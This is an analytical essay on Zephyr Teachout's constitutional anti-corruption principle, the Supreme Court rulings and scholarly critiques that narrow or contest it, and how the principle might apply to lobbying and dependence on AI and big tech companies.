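# Zephyr Teachout's Anti-Corruption Principle and the Political Power of AI Companies

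## What Teachout means by corruption, and where the Constitution forbids it

The anti-corruption principle is the theory that the structure of the US Constitution contains a commitment against using public power for private ends, and that judges should weigh this commitment in cases about elections, lobbying and campaign money much as they weigh the separation of powers. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, set out the theory in *The Anti-Corruption Principle*, a 2009 article in the Cornell Law Review. She had earlier run online organizing for Howard Dean's presidential campaign, and in 2014 she ran for governor of New York on an anti-corruption platform, winning close to 35 percent of the Democratic primary vote. She built the theory with lobbyists and campaign donors in mind, well before AI companies became large political spenders.

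### A definition that turns on motive

Teachout defines corruption broadly. She argues that for the delegates who wrote the Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, political corruption meant "self-serving use of public power for private ends". This includes bribery, decisions that officials make to serve private wealth or the executive "because of dependent relationships", and the use of a public post to get rich. She adds the words "without limitation", so the definition can cover other conduct too.

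For Teachout, whether an act is corrupt depends on the attitude behind it. An official whose decision enriches a local business is corrupt if he sought that benefit, even if every step was legal, but not if the benefit was an accident. Gouverneur Morris, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, worried that legislators would use their lawful power to print paper money to make themselves richer. Teachout gives the example of two men who visit their mothers, who have Alzheimer's disease. Both visit regularly and are affectionate, but the second comes mainly because of the will. She argues that most people see a difference between the two and would expect the second man's care to get worse over time.

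Teachout admits that her definition of corruption will never be as exact as a criminal statute. She compares corruption to clinical depression, which doctors can test for only by its traces. She proposes that courts use an "evolving standard" like the one for cruel and unusual punishment, which would tie judges to the history but let them apply it to acts nobody had thought of in 1787. A definition that depends on what an official is thinking is obviously hard to apply, and on her reading the framers mostly avoided the need to judge officials' thoughts.

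### What the framers were afraid of

There is strong evidence that corruption was on the delegates' minds. James Madison's notes record 15 delegates using the word 54 times, and the subject came up on almost a quarter of the days they met. In Madison's notes and those of another delegate, Robert Yates, "corrupt" and "corruption" appear twice as often as "faction" or "violence". The *Federalist Papers*, essays written to win public support for the new Constitution, mention corruption 22 times and "factions" 17 times, yet the index to a standard edition has 45 references to factions and none to corruption. George Mason of Virginia warned the Convention that if it did not guard against corruption, "our government will soon be at an end".

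Counts like these show that the delegates were preoccupied with corruption, but not that they all meant the same thing by it. To show that they shared a meaning, Teachout turns to what they had read and seen.

The framers had read Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, whom they cited more than any other authority. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he argued that a popular government depends on virtue, meaning people's willingness to put the public good ahead of their own. Without it, citizens "grow fond of silver", lose interest in public affairs and wait quietly for their payments. The framers had also watched the British king use money and patronage to win over members of Parliament, many of whom had sought their seats for that reason. Pierce Butler told the Convention that a man goes into Parliament "to get an office for himself or friends, or both". A member who held a paid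 post from the Crown, or hoped for one, had reason to vote the Crown's way without an explicit deal. There were American cases too. Samuel Chase lost his position in 1778 after trying to use inside information from the Continental Congress to make money on flour.

### The clauses

Teachout lists more than twenty features of the Constitution that she connects to worries about corruption. She concedes that many also had other purposes, sometimes more important ones.

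Article I, Section 9 forbids anyone who holds a federal office of profit or trust to accept a present, payment, office or title "of any kind whatever" from a king, prince or foreign state, unless Congress consents. France was an ally and many of the delegates were fond of it, but it was also powerful and had no real stake in America's future. An envoy who accepted French jewels might start to favor French interests out of gratitude.

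Section 6 of the same article bars members of Congress from holding another federal civil office while they serve. During the term for which they were elected, they also may not take an office that Congress created, or whose pay it raised, in that time. Without these rules, legislators could create comfortable posts for themselves, and a president could keep members loyal by promising them one. Mason called the clause "the corner-stone" on which American liberties depended. Some delegates wanted a one-year waiting period or a total ban on later office, and the final text was a compromise. The clause applies only to government posts. Teachout sees the modern counterpart of the old danger in representatives who neglect their duties because they have been promised jobs in the lobbying industry, which no clause covers.

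The size of the House of Representatives was another kind of protection against corruption. Large bodies are more expensive to bribe, and secrets are harder to keep in them. Madison thought "the difficulty of acting in concert for purposes of corruption" would make legislators safer. George Washington's only contribution to the Convention's debates was to ask for a bigger House.

Short terms in the House also guard against corruption. In *Federalist* No. 41, Madison traced the corruption of the House of Commons to its seven-year terms and small electorate, which gave members plenty of time to grow close to the Crown and little reason to think about voters. Direct election every two years leaves less room for that kind of attachment. The delegates also required members of the House to live in the state they represent. Mason feared that a rich man would otherwise "purchase an Election" for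 a dependant in a place where he himself did not live.

### From clauses to a principle

Teachout uses this history to argue that judges should treat the anti-corruption principle as they treat the separation of powers. No clause of the Constitution states either principle, but judges infer the separation of powers from the way the document's parts fit together, and they strike down statutes that violate it. She takes this method from Charles Black, a constitutional scholar who defended reasoning from the structure of the document as a whole. She argues that the fear of corruption was a reason for calling the Convention, a test that delegates applied to one design after another, and an argument for ratification in the states.

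She adds a comparison meant to embarrass conservative judges. The Supreme Court has inferred from the Constitution's structure that nobody may sue a state without its consent, although the text contains no such rule and the framers debated it far less than corruption. She argues that a Court that accepts this inference should also accept an anti-corruption principle. The argument works well only against people who accept the state-immunity cases, and Teachout grants that structural reasoning, used too freely, could bring in almost any opinion that was popular in 1787. She does have a precedent in *Ex parte Yarbrough* (1884), where the justices held that Congress must have the power to protect federal elections from "violence and corruption" and dismissed the objection that no clause expressly granted it.

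Courts now treat preventing corruption, which the Supreme Court defines narrowly, as a government interest that can sometimes justify limits on speech. Teachout would give it the same constitutional standing as free speech, and would let Congress act against corruption unless there were strong constitutional reasons not to. She imagines a statute that bars lobbyists for life from running for Congress or working for a member, bars members from becoming lobbyists, and makes lobbyists report their activities every week. A former member who has joined a lobbying firm sues under the First Amendment. A court that accepted Teachout's principle would start with the Convention debates instead of free speech, ask how the ban affects the incentives of people in and around Congress, and then weigh the two constitutional interests as equals. Teachout does not say who would win, and a judge could accept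 the principle and still strike the statute down.

### Rules that do not ask about motive

Five years later Teachout expanded the argument into a history, *Corruption in America* (2014). It opens with Benjamin Franklin leaving Paris in 1785 after several years as an American envoy. Louis XVI gave him a portrait of the king in a golden case, surrounded by 408 diamonds. European courts expected such presents, and nobody accused Franklin of a deal. He had no plans to return to the post. But the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that bound the states before the Constitution, required Congress to approve any gift from a foreign government. Franklin asked for approval, and Congress let him keep the portrait.

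Teachout's point is that a gift influences the person who receives it. Someone who has just received 408 diamonds will find it hard to criticize the giver. The rule applied to Franklin whether or not he had secretly promised the king's ministers anything, so no jury had to find out if he had.

She calls such rules "structural, or prophylactic", though a plainer name is bright-line rules. They ban a tempting situation in advance, or put conditions on it, so that nobody has to prove a corrupt motive. Bribery statutes instead punish corrupt intent after the fact, and Teachout thinks such laws fail whether they are written narrowly or broadly. A narrow law catches only clumsy offenders, like the politician William Jefferson, who hid his cash in a freezer. A broad law that forbids giving any "thing of value" with "intent to influence" the government could cover a candidate who promises to help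 a teachers' group in return for its endorsement. Prosecutors could also use it against their political enemies.

Bright-line rules also restrict innocent people. Franklin, for example, may have been perfectly loyal, and an honest and capable outsider cannot run for the House in a state where she does not live. Teachout accepts this and describes the residency rule as an imperfect but practical protection for the public.

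In Teachout's account, the rules also reduce temptation, as well as removing the need to prove intent. In the 2009 article she compared them to keeping casinos out of downtown. The framers thought that people of ordinary decency would mostly do their duty if the gap between duty and self-interest stayed small, but that a large enough gap would eventually corrupt them. This psychological claim sounds plausible, but Teachout supports it mainly by showing that the framers believed it.

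### One legislator and a hoped-for job

A hypothetical case helps distinguish Teachout's idea of corruption from several similar ones. Suppose a state senator chairs a committee considering a bill that would require pipeline companies to inspect their lines every year. She changes the requirement to every five years, hoping that one of the companies will hire her when she retires, though none has offered her anything.

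Bribery law does not apply here because there was no exchange. If an executive had promised the senator a job in return for the amendment and she had agreed, that would be quid pro quo corruption, a trade of money or favours for an official act. Teachout regards a bribe as evidence of corruption, not the corruption itself, so by her definition the senator is already corrupt. The senator would not be corrupt if she had honestly concluded that yearly inspections were a waste of money and had taken a pipeline job years later. The two votes look identical from the outside. A bright-line rule, such as a two-year ban on working for companies with business before one's committee, would treat both versions of the senator alike and would be a little unfair to the honest one.

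Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and an ally of Teachout's, would judge the senate as a whole rather than the individual senator. Lessig (2015), in *Corrupt and Unequal, Both*, argued that an institution is corrupt when something interferes with the way its designers meant it to work. His example is an apartment whose heating starts to respond to the neighbour's thermostat as well as its own, so that the old woman who lives there cannot get the temperature she wants, though nobody has behaved badly. Madison meant the House to depend "on the people alone", and Lessig calls it corrupt because it now also depends on a tiny number of campaign funders. He thinks the members of the present Congress are individually the least corrupt in history. On this view, one senator daydreaming about a pipeline job matters little, but the senate would be corrupt if most members counted on such jobs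 and legislated accordingly, even if each of them was decent.

Lessig also examined 325 founding-era uses of the word "corruption". Only six referred to a quid pro quo, and 57 percent described institutions. He presented the count in a brief to the Supreme Court in a campaign-finance case, so it is an advocate's count, but quid pro quo would still account for a small minority of the uses even if he had misclassified quite a few. His idea overlaps heavily with Teachout's, since her definition already includes decisions made out of dependence. They differ over blame, because she treats a moral failing as central to corruption and his version doesn't require one.

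A different complaint about the senator is that influence over her is unequal, because the pipeline company can offer her a salaried job and the people who live along the pipeline cannot. The legal scholar David Strauss has argued that corruption is mostly this kind of inequality, so enough equality would remove most of the worry. Teachout disagrees. If the residents could offer an equally good job, the senator would simply have two possible buyers. Lessig takes a middle position, arguing that dependence on a few rich funders is corrupt because it denies other citizens an equal part in deciding who can run.

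Regulatory capture, finally, happens when the people who oversee an industry come to serve it. It can happen without any self-seeking. If the senator has listened only to pipeline engineers for ten years and sincerely believes that an inspection every five years is plenty, the industry has captured her, but she is not corrupt by Teachout's definition.

### Citizens and companies

Teachout would also find fault with the pipeline company, because in her account the framers thought of citizenship as a public office that its holder can abuse. Citizens may ask the government for what they want, but they owe it honesty and some thought for how their request will affect others. Her example of a corrupt citizen is a man who praises a bridge for its public benefits when he wants it because the site will enrich him more than his competitor. This matches ordinary usage, since people call the lobbyist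 Jack Abramoff corrupt as well as the members of Congress he corrupted.

Her best legal authority is *Trist v. Child*, a U.S. Supreme Court case that lawyers usually date to 1874, though the official record puts the decision in March 1875. Nicholas Trist wanted the government to pay him for his work on the 1848 treaty that ended the war with Mexico. He hired Linus Child of Boston to pursue the claim, promising him a quarter of whatever Congress granted. Child, and after his death his son, asked members individually for their support. The son urged Trist to enlist everyone he knew, even anyone who knew a page, "for a page often gets a vote". Congress appropriated $14,559 in 1871, but Trist refused to pay the promised quarter, and the son sued.

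The Court would not enforce the contract. Justice Swayne separated work that appeals to lawmakers' reason, such as drafting a petition, collecting facts or arguing before a committee, from personal solicitation. People could sell only the first. Nobody had alleged a bribe, and Swayne saw no reason to think the Childs had done anything other paid lobbyists did not do. The contract failed because of the temptation such contracts create, above all when the fee depends on success. This is a judge-made bright-line rule, and it did not depend on the Childs' character. The Court did not make lobbying a crime, and it said the same services would have been lawful if the Childs had provided them for free.

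In a 2012 talk, Teachout compared the agreement to a contract for prostitution, which nobody can ask the authorities to enforce (Hannah Arendt Center, *Campaign Finance Laws and the First Amendment*). *The Unenforceable Corrupt Contract* (Teachout, 2011) explored whether legislatures could use the old approach to limit the enforcement of contracts that they may not ban outright.

Swayne also wrote the sentences that Teachout relies on for the duties of citizens. He said that officials hold their posts as trusts, and that a citizen who deals with them has a "correlative duty" to show "truth, frankness, and integrity". He added that if the country's "great corporations" hired such agents to get a general law passed for their private benefit, every right-minded man would see employer and employed alike as "steeped in corruption". But the case involved no corporation, and later courts did not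 have to follow a remark that was unnecessary to the decision.

Teachout says little about companies in the 2009 article. In a footnote, she observes that the modern corporation did not exist in 1787 and suggests that the framers' fear of foreign powers might carry over to it. A company's legal loyalties, like the French king's, are to something other than the public good, and rich companies create dependence when they hire and please the people who govern. In her conclusion, she puts wealthy corporations in the place of the wealthy foreigners whom the framers feared. She suggests this comparison without fully working it out, and it leaves open the hard question of whose motive counts in a company if corruption is a matter of motive. Executives may sincerely believe that what is good for the firm is good for the country, and sometimes they will be right. The foreign-gifts clause avoided this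 problem because applying it did not require knowing what Louis XVI intended. For companies, then, the principle is probably more useful as a source of rules about who may pay, hire or fund whom than as an accusation against any particular firm.

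## Why courts and critics resist the principle

The Supreme Court now strikes down many rules about who may fund politicians as violations of the First Amendment. The only reason it accepts for limiting campaign money is to prevent corruption or the appearance of it, and it defines corruption much more narrowly than Teachout does.

### How the Supreme Court narrowed corruption

The framework comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had capped what people could give to federal candidates and what they could spend independently to help them. The justices upheld the caps on contributions, because a large contribution might be payment for a favor, but struck down the caps on independent spending as unconstitutional limits on speech. In their view, someone who buys ads without consulting the candidate is less likely to get anything in return. They also refused to let Congress restrict some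 people's speech to make everyone's influence more equal.

That left corruption as the main ground for regulation, and the Court never clearly explained what the word meant. According to *Bring Back Corruption!*, political scientist Drutman's broadly sympathetic review of Teachout's 2014 book, this ambiguity did little harm to campaign-finance law at first. As late as 2003, the Court took a fairly broad view of corruption when it upheld a ban on unlimited gifts to political parties.

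In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court voted five to four to strike down a law that stopped corporations and unions from using their general funds for independent campaign ads. The majority held that independent expenditures do not corrupt or appear to corrupt, and that gaining access to a politician is not corruption. The principle has probably come closest to being law in Justice Stevens's dissent, which three other justices joined and which relied on Teachout's article, published a year earlier. *Citizens United and the Scope of Professor Teachout's Anti-Corruption Principle* (Tillman, 2012) records that Justice Scalia, who voted with the majority, cited the article disapprovingly.

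In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Court struck down the cap on one person's total contributions to all federal candidates, parties and committees, which was $117,000 in 2012. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may target only quid pro quo corruption, so the possibility that big spenders will gain "influence over or access to" officials does not justify a limit.

Roberts took his definition of corruption from a criminal case. In *Quid Pro Con*, a reply to Drutman, Teachout says she thinks this was a mistake. Courts read bribery statutes narrowly because a vague crime is unfair to the accused. That is a reason to write criminal laws carefully, but it does not show that corruption is rare or narrow. It also matters little for a donation cap, since a donor can read the number and know what the law allows.

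*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned a criminal statute rather than the Constitution, but it narrowed the law in the same direction. James Snyder, the mayor of Portage, Indiana, received $13,000 from a truck company that had sold the city about $1.1 million worth of garbage trucks. He said the money was for consulting. The Court held 6-3 that the federal bribery law for state and local officials covers payments made or agreed on before the official act, but not rewards that come afterwards. States can still forbid such rewards, and a separate statute forbids them for federal officials. By Teachout's definition, a mayor who steers a contract in the hope of such a reward is as corrupt as the senator hoping for a pipeline job.

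In the latest ruling, *NRSC v. FEC*, issued on June 30, 2026, the Court struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates. Lucas (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Clears Way for Coordination With Candidates, Parties in Fundraising* that the vote was again 6-3, with Justice Kavanaugh writing for the majority and Justice Kagan dissenting. The majority overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld the limits partly to curb donors' "undue influence" on officeholders. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court rejected undue influence as a ground for regulation and repeated that only quid pro quo corruption qualifies. Defenders of the limits had also warned that donors could use a party to get around the caps on gifts to candidates. The majority answered that those caps, disclosure,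 and the rules on earmarked gifts already addressed this risk.

Much of what Teachout calls corruption is undue influence without a deal. Six justices have therefore plainly rejected her definition, though they did not name her.

### Super PACs and the Maine case

*Citizens United* allowed unlimited independent spending, but it did not decide whether people could make unlimited gifts to the groups that do the spending. Three months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that they could. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a committee that only spends independently. The ruling created the super PAC, which may accept gifts of any size as long as it gives nothing to candidates. Other courts followed, and the Supreme Court never reviewed the decision (Bangor Daily News, 2025).

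Lessig (2026), in *If not now, when?*, argues that the inference is a logical mistake because *Citizens United* dealt with the link between a spender and a candidate. If those two coordinate, the law treats the spending as a contribution and caps it. No such rule separates the donor from the candidate. Suppose a mining company's owner tells a senator over dinner that he is about to give $5 million to the super PAC that supports her. The super PAC never speaks to her, so its ads are independent, yet the owner and the senator have had every chance to reach an understanding. An explicit trade would still be a bribe, but *Buckley* allowed caps on contributions because bribery laws catch only the most blatant deals.

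Maine is testing this argument. In November 2024, 74.9 percent of its voters approved an initiative that caps gifts to a PAC for independent spending in state and local races at $5,000 a year. It also requires PACs to disclose how much each contributor gave, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. Two PACs sued. On July 15, 2025, the court permanently blocked the law because it found that *Citizens United* rules out such caps, according to *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*, a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which backed the challengers. Lessig, who backs the law, says the judge accepted that gifts to super PACs can corrupt but thought precedent required her to block it. The federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on July 29, 2026 (Miller 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). It appears not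 to have ruled by early December.

Maine could win without Teachout's principle. Equal Citizens (2025), Lessig's group, stresses that the Supreme Court has consistently upheld contribution limits to prevent quid pro quo corruption, so the state can accept the narrow definition and argue that super PAC gifts fall within it. But both sides have also raised founding-era history. The reply brief that Equal Citizens (2026) published includes an argument that the framers saw laws like Maine's as compatible with the First Amendment. The challengers filed a declaration by Seth Barrett Tillman, a legal scholar in Ireland who has debated Teachout since 2012.

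### Which offices the clauses cover

Tillman argues that a principle judges infer from specific constitutional clauses can't reach further than those clauses do. Teachout relies heavily on the ban on foreign gifts, which applies to anyone who holds an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States. Tillman says this phrase covers appointed officials, such as ambassadors and customs collectors, but not elected ones. If he is right, Teachout has drawn a principle about elections from a clause that does not apply to elected politicians.

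Tillman has some good evidence that elected officials do not hold office "under the United States". The Constitution says that no "Senator or Representative, or Person holding an Office" under the United States may serve as a presidential elector. That wording would be odd if senators already held such offices. British statutes used a similar phrase, "office under the Crown", which did not include seats in Parliament. In 1792 the Senate asked Alexander Hamilton for a list of every person in civil office under the United States, except judges. Tillman (2013) points out in *The Original Public Meaning of the Foreign Emoluments Clause* that Hamilton's ninety-page reply listed no elected officials.

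The word "accept" is also hard to apply to super PACs. When a super PAC buys ads, the money never passes through the candidate's hands, and the candidate may have no say in how the group spends it. Tillman argues that such a candidate has accepted nothing. He also doubts Teachout's claim that the framers were "obsessed" with corruption, since the delegates of 1787 loosened the stricter version of the clause in the Articles of Confederation. That version also covered state officials and had no exception for gifts that Congress approved, although Congress made exceptions anyway, including for Franklin.

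Teachout replied in 2012 that the clause does cover elected officials, both state and federal. Her claim about state officials looks weak, but many others agree with her about federal ones, and Tillman admits that some evidence supports her. Take Care's *Foreign Emoluments, Alexander Hamilton, and a Twitter Kerfuffle*, a legal blog post, says that nearly everyone, including President Trump's own lawyers, thinks the clause binds the president. Point of Order's *The Office of Congressional Ethics Throws a Hand Grenade* notes that the House Ethics Manual suggests it also binds members of the House. Other clauses on Teachout's list plainly restrict elected officials. The rule against taking newly created offices, for example, names senators and representatives.

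None of this refutes Tillman's better argument. He imagines a constitution with thirty clauses against corruption, each covering a different mix of officials. Readers could tell that its drafters disliked corruption, but not whom a general principle should cover, because each clause was a separate compromise between preventing corruption and other goals. He says the same is true of the real Constitution.

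In 2014 Teachout answered by turning to a different question. She asked what judges should do, assuming that fighting corruption was a purpose of the whole Constitution. Judges already use the purpose of a single clause to fill gaps in its text. If they can apply a purpose of the whole Constitution as they apply the separation of powers, the anti-corruption principle need not be limited to what the foreign-gifts clause covers.

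This is a fair answer to the argument about offices, but it leaves open how far judges should take the principle. The separation of powers is vague too, but judges have two centuries of decisions to guide them in applying it, and they would have very few to guide them in applying Teachout's principle to campaign spending.

Tillman's position has hardened. In 2012 and 2013 he accepted a free-standing principle that covered only appointed federal officials, and he conceded that Teachout's comparison between companies and foreign governments might have some force for those officials. In the Maine declaration, which he excerpted in *Tillman on "Corruption" in a Free Speech Case* (2025), he denies that the framers' worries, apart from the text, establish any free-standing principle. He notes that the delegates considered making "corruption" grounds for impeachment and then dropped the word. It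 appears in the Constitution only in "corruption of blood", an unrelated phrase about the families of traitors.

### Free speech and selfish citizens

Martin Redish and Elana Nightingale Dawson think Teachout's remedy would do more damage than the corruption. In *Worse than the Disease* (2012), they argue that the principle threatens free expression and would let judges define the public good. Teachout wants citizens to think of the public as well as themselves, but Redish and Dawson defend adversary democracy, in which people press their own interests against one another. In their view, a dairy farmer who campaigns for a milk subsidy only because it would pay off his loan does nothing wrong, and the First Amendment protects him whatever his motives. Tillman notes that they also show that special interests and faction had a prominent place in the framers' thinking, which gives their position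 some historical support.

The columnist George Will had made this complaint more bluntly in Townhall's *End Run on Free Speech* (2009). He wrote that corruption, as Teachout understands it, "encompasses most of contemporary politics", so a power to fight it would include the power to regulate most political speech.

The danger is greatest when incumbents write the rules. A state legislature might ban anyone from spending more than $10,000 on ads that name a legislator in the three months before an election. The law would restrain rich donors but also protect every sitting member from criticism. A court today would probably strike it down easily. The legislature would have a better chance of defending it if preventing corruption had the same constitutional standing as speech.

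Teachout has two good replies. Under her principle, courts weigh corruption against speech, and speech can still prevail. And by her own definition, legislators who silence critics to keep their seats are using public power for private ends, so a judge who took her principle seriously should be suspicious of this law. Several of her favorite reforms also don't limit what anyone may say. Public funding of campaigns gives candidates money from another source, and a ban on lobbying jobs for former legislators restricts their careers more than what they can say.

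The objection mostly holds for spending caps, though. Bright-line rules spare courts from examining the motives of the people who must obey them, but a judge would still have to examine the legislators' motives to tell an honest cap from a self-serving one.

### Whose public good?

If corruption means putting private interests above the public good, a judge apparently has to know what the public good is. Drutman worked in the Senate while Congress wrote the Dodd-Frank financial reform, and he recalls that every bank lobbyist had a story about how more regulation would hurt the public. Some of them presumably believed it. Many people also sincerely think low taxes on the rich are good for everyone, and Drutman asks whether lobbying for such ideas is corruption.

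Dawood (2014) argues that legislators' corrupt responsiveness is hard to distinguish from the acceptable kind, which voters want. *On Constructing a Corruption Principle* argues, against Teachout, that nobody can explain why a particular act is corrupt without a political theory of what makes it wrong.

Tillman's declaration gives the example of Thomas Jefferson, who as secretary of state in 1791 hired Philip Freneau as a translating clerk, hoping he would start a newspaper to attack Alexander Hamilton's allies. Freneau did, and as far as anyone knows he was also a capable translator, so the public got the work it paid for. But Jefferson had also used a public salary to help his own faction. Tillman thinks it is impossible to say whether the framers would have considered this corrupt.

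Teachout replies with an example of two imaginary lawmakers. Alex wants to keep a cap on the number of charter schools in his state. He knows that some rich hedge-fund managers disagree and could pay for a challenger or attack ads, so he keeps quiet and works on other things. Brenda wants to lift the cap. The two may also disagree about whether to consult the public or trust their own judgment, and even about what makes something good. We can see that money is stopping Alex from pursuing what he believes in without settling these disagreements. A law that reduced the donors' influence would also free Brenda if the donors turned against her. Teachout concludes that courts can usually uphold such a law without choosing between the two lawmakers' views, though she admits that the disagreements will sometimes cause problems.

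This works quite well for laws that reduce pressure on all lawmakers. A critic could still object that attack ads hurt Alex only if they persuade voters, and that politicians in a democracy ought to fear voters. Teachout's best answer is that Alex, in the example, gives in before any ads run, so voters never hear the argument about charter schools.

Teachout's reply is less useful for judging one person, because it offers no way to decide whether Jefferson was corrupt or whether a bank lobbyist who believes his own story is. A legislature could avoid the Freneau problem with a bright-line rule barring government clerks from running newspapers.

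### What 1787 can settle

The historian Jill Lepore agrees with Teachout that corruption meant much more than bribery in the eighteenth century. In a *New Yorker* essay excerpted in History News Network's *Does the Constitution protect corruption?*, she calls this interesting but "not especially helpful". She thinks Teachout is taking an idea from the eighteenth century and using it to overturn a modern ruling, as the conservative Tea Party movement did with the word "liberty".

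Teachout's best evidence is about dependence. Early Americans thought that people who relied on others for their living could not vote independently, so their votes were corrupt. Lawmakers used this reasoning to deny the vote to wives, servants, workers and tenants. Property requirements for voting fell in the nineteenth century only after reformers persuaded others that excluding so many people was worse than the risk of corruption. Anyone who asks judges to revive the founders' idea of corruption has to explain why this part should be left out.

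Teachout anticipated some of these objections in 2009, when she wrote that readers could learn from the founders' view of corruption without adopting the elitism that sometimes came with it. She added that her argument did not depend on any one way of interpreting the Constitution, and that the framers' fears deserve attention because they were wise. This position is reasonable, but it makes quoting Madison somewhat less persuasive. If judges should keep only the wise parts of the founders' thinking, those parts need a defense that does not rest on the founders' authority. On the other hand, when Americans ended property requirements, they weighed corruption against another democratic value and decided that the other value mattered more, which is the kind of weighing Teachout wants courts to do.

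### Three claims that can come apart

In *Corruption and Careful Reading*, her answer to Will published in The Nation, Teachout described her 2009 article as basically historical, "with a contemporary claim". Her work actually contains three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

The modest form of Teachout's historical claim, that the framers feared corruption and meant more by it than bribery, is fairly secure. Lepore accepts it. Tillman agrees that every delegate wanted to limit corruption, but he doubts that they shared a definition of it or put fighting it above their other goals.

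The legal claim is that this history should lead judges to give the anti-corruption principle independent weight. The history alone doesn't establish that, because someone can believe the framers were obsessed with corruption and still think courts should enforce only the clauses the framers wrote. The legal claim is also in the weakest position. Four justices drew on Teachout's history in 2010, but after *NRSC* no lower court can uphold a limit on campaign money simply because it reduces donors' influence.

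The moral claim is that it is wrong for private interests to capture public power, whether or not the Constitution forbids it. The state senator who weakened pipeline inspections in the hope of a job wronged the people who live along the pipeline. Voters can act on the moral claim without waiting for the Supreme Court, and legislatures can act on it through rules the Court still allows, such as disclosure requirements and caps on gifts to candidates. But without the framers' authority to rely on, people who accuse a company of capturing public power have to show that it got its way at the public's expense, and the company will usually say that the public gained.

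## Lobbying, public office and government dependence on AI companies

Teachout has written about AI companies mainly as monopolies. In her columns for The Nation in 2025 and 2026, she argues that a few technology firms have become powerful enough to threaten self-government. These columns do not invoke her 2009 constitutional anti-corruption principle, so applying it to AI companies requires further argument.

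### From tempted officials to private power

Teachout (2025), in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, looks at cloud computing, the business of renting out servers for storing data and running software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of this market. Drawing on a report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, she says that these companies make it hard for customers to leave and use their control of the cloud to shut out AI competitors. An AI start-up may have to rent its servers from a company that sells a rival product. Teachout calls owning the infrastructure while running services on it "an untenable conflict of interest". She adds that hospitals and businesses rely on these firms so heavily that the firms are "too embedded to fail", and that the firms know they can use this dependence to dictate policy.

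That October, in *So Long as Oligarchs Control the Public Square, There Will Be Corruption* (2025), she wrote about government pressure on companies. The chair of the Federal Communications Commission had threatened media companies over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended him. Teachout thinks the threat was possible only because so few companies own the media. She also notes that technology executives praise President Trump while he grants them tariff exceptions. She blames "a structural flaw in our system" rather than Mark Zuckerberg's character, and concludes that protections against corruption "must be structural".

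This is a change of emphasis from 2009, when Teachout argued that a person's motives made an act corrupt. She now treats Zuckerberg's character as irrelevant, which brings her closer to Lessig. She still prefers rules set in advance. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, she compared preventive antitrust law to limits on campaign contributions and said both work better than "trying to hunt down every single bad actor".

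The extension is convincing where it concerns officials. If one company runs the servers for a state's courts and benefits offices, the governor has a reason to treat it leniently, and Teachout's definition always covered decisions made out of dependence. The extension is weaker as a claim that private power is itself corrupt. A cloud company that overcharges a start-up may be breaking the law, but nobody has misused public power. To call this corruption, one has to think of the company as a kind of government. Teachout (2026), in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*, quotes Gilded Age populists who thought of monopolies that way.

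The constitutional history also gives less support here. The framers wrote clauses about foreign gifts and newly created offices, but none about monopolies, although Thomas Jefferson wanted one. Teachout says the Convention treated the idea as implicit in other freedoms, but her essay offers no evidence for this, and a judge could just as easily conclude that the delegates didn't want such a clause. It is therefore safer to apply the principle to what AI companies do to people who hold public power.

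### Counting lobbyists

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. They searched disclosure forms for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centers and autonomous vehicles, and counted everyone who reported such work at least once during the year. This method misses lobbyists who worked on data centers but wrote only "energy infrastructure." It also counts in full a hospital lobbyist who spent the year on Medicare and mentioned AI once.

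Corporate clients accounted for 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55, but Walmart and the American Hospital Association had 28 each. Much of the growth therefore comes from ordinary businesses that have started to care about AI. Tanglis and O'Grady say the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their count can't establish that, because Congress also fails to pass many bills that face little opposition from lobbyists.

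Spending on AI lobbying has also grown. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, reported that Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. In the third quarter Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO and Issue One seem to count differently, since POGO's growth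 rate implies about $6.1 million for these three companies in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to about $4.4 million.

These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Mitchell and Farrell (2026), in *The AI Data Center Race and Big Tech Monopoly Power*, cite a projection that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will make $700 billion in capital expenditures in 2026. Not all of the lobbying money goes to the same side, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants more AI oversight, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, which favors stronger safeguards, outspent OpenAI in both the first and second quarters. In the first, it spent $1.6 million to OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

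Lobbying is a right, which is an obvious objection to treating any of this as corruption, but it is an objection to banning lobbying, and Teachout doesn't want to ban it. Even the Court in *Trist v. Child* let people sell factual work and open argument. The objection to a ban is a good one, because the First Amendment protects petitioning the government and companies often know things that legislators need to. If a bill gives developers three days to report a safety incident, for instance, the developers are the ones who can say how long it takes to find out what happened.

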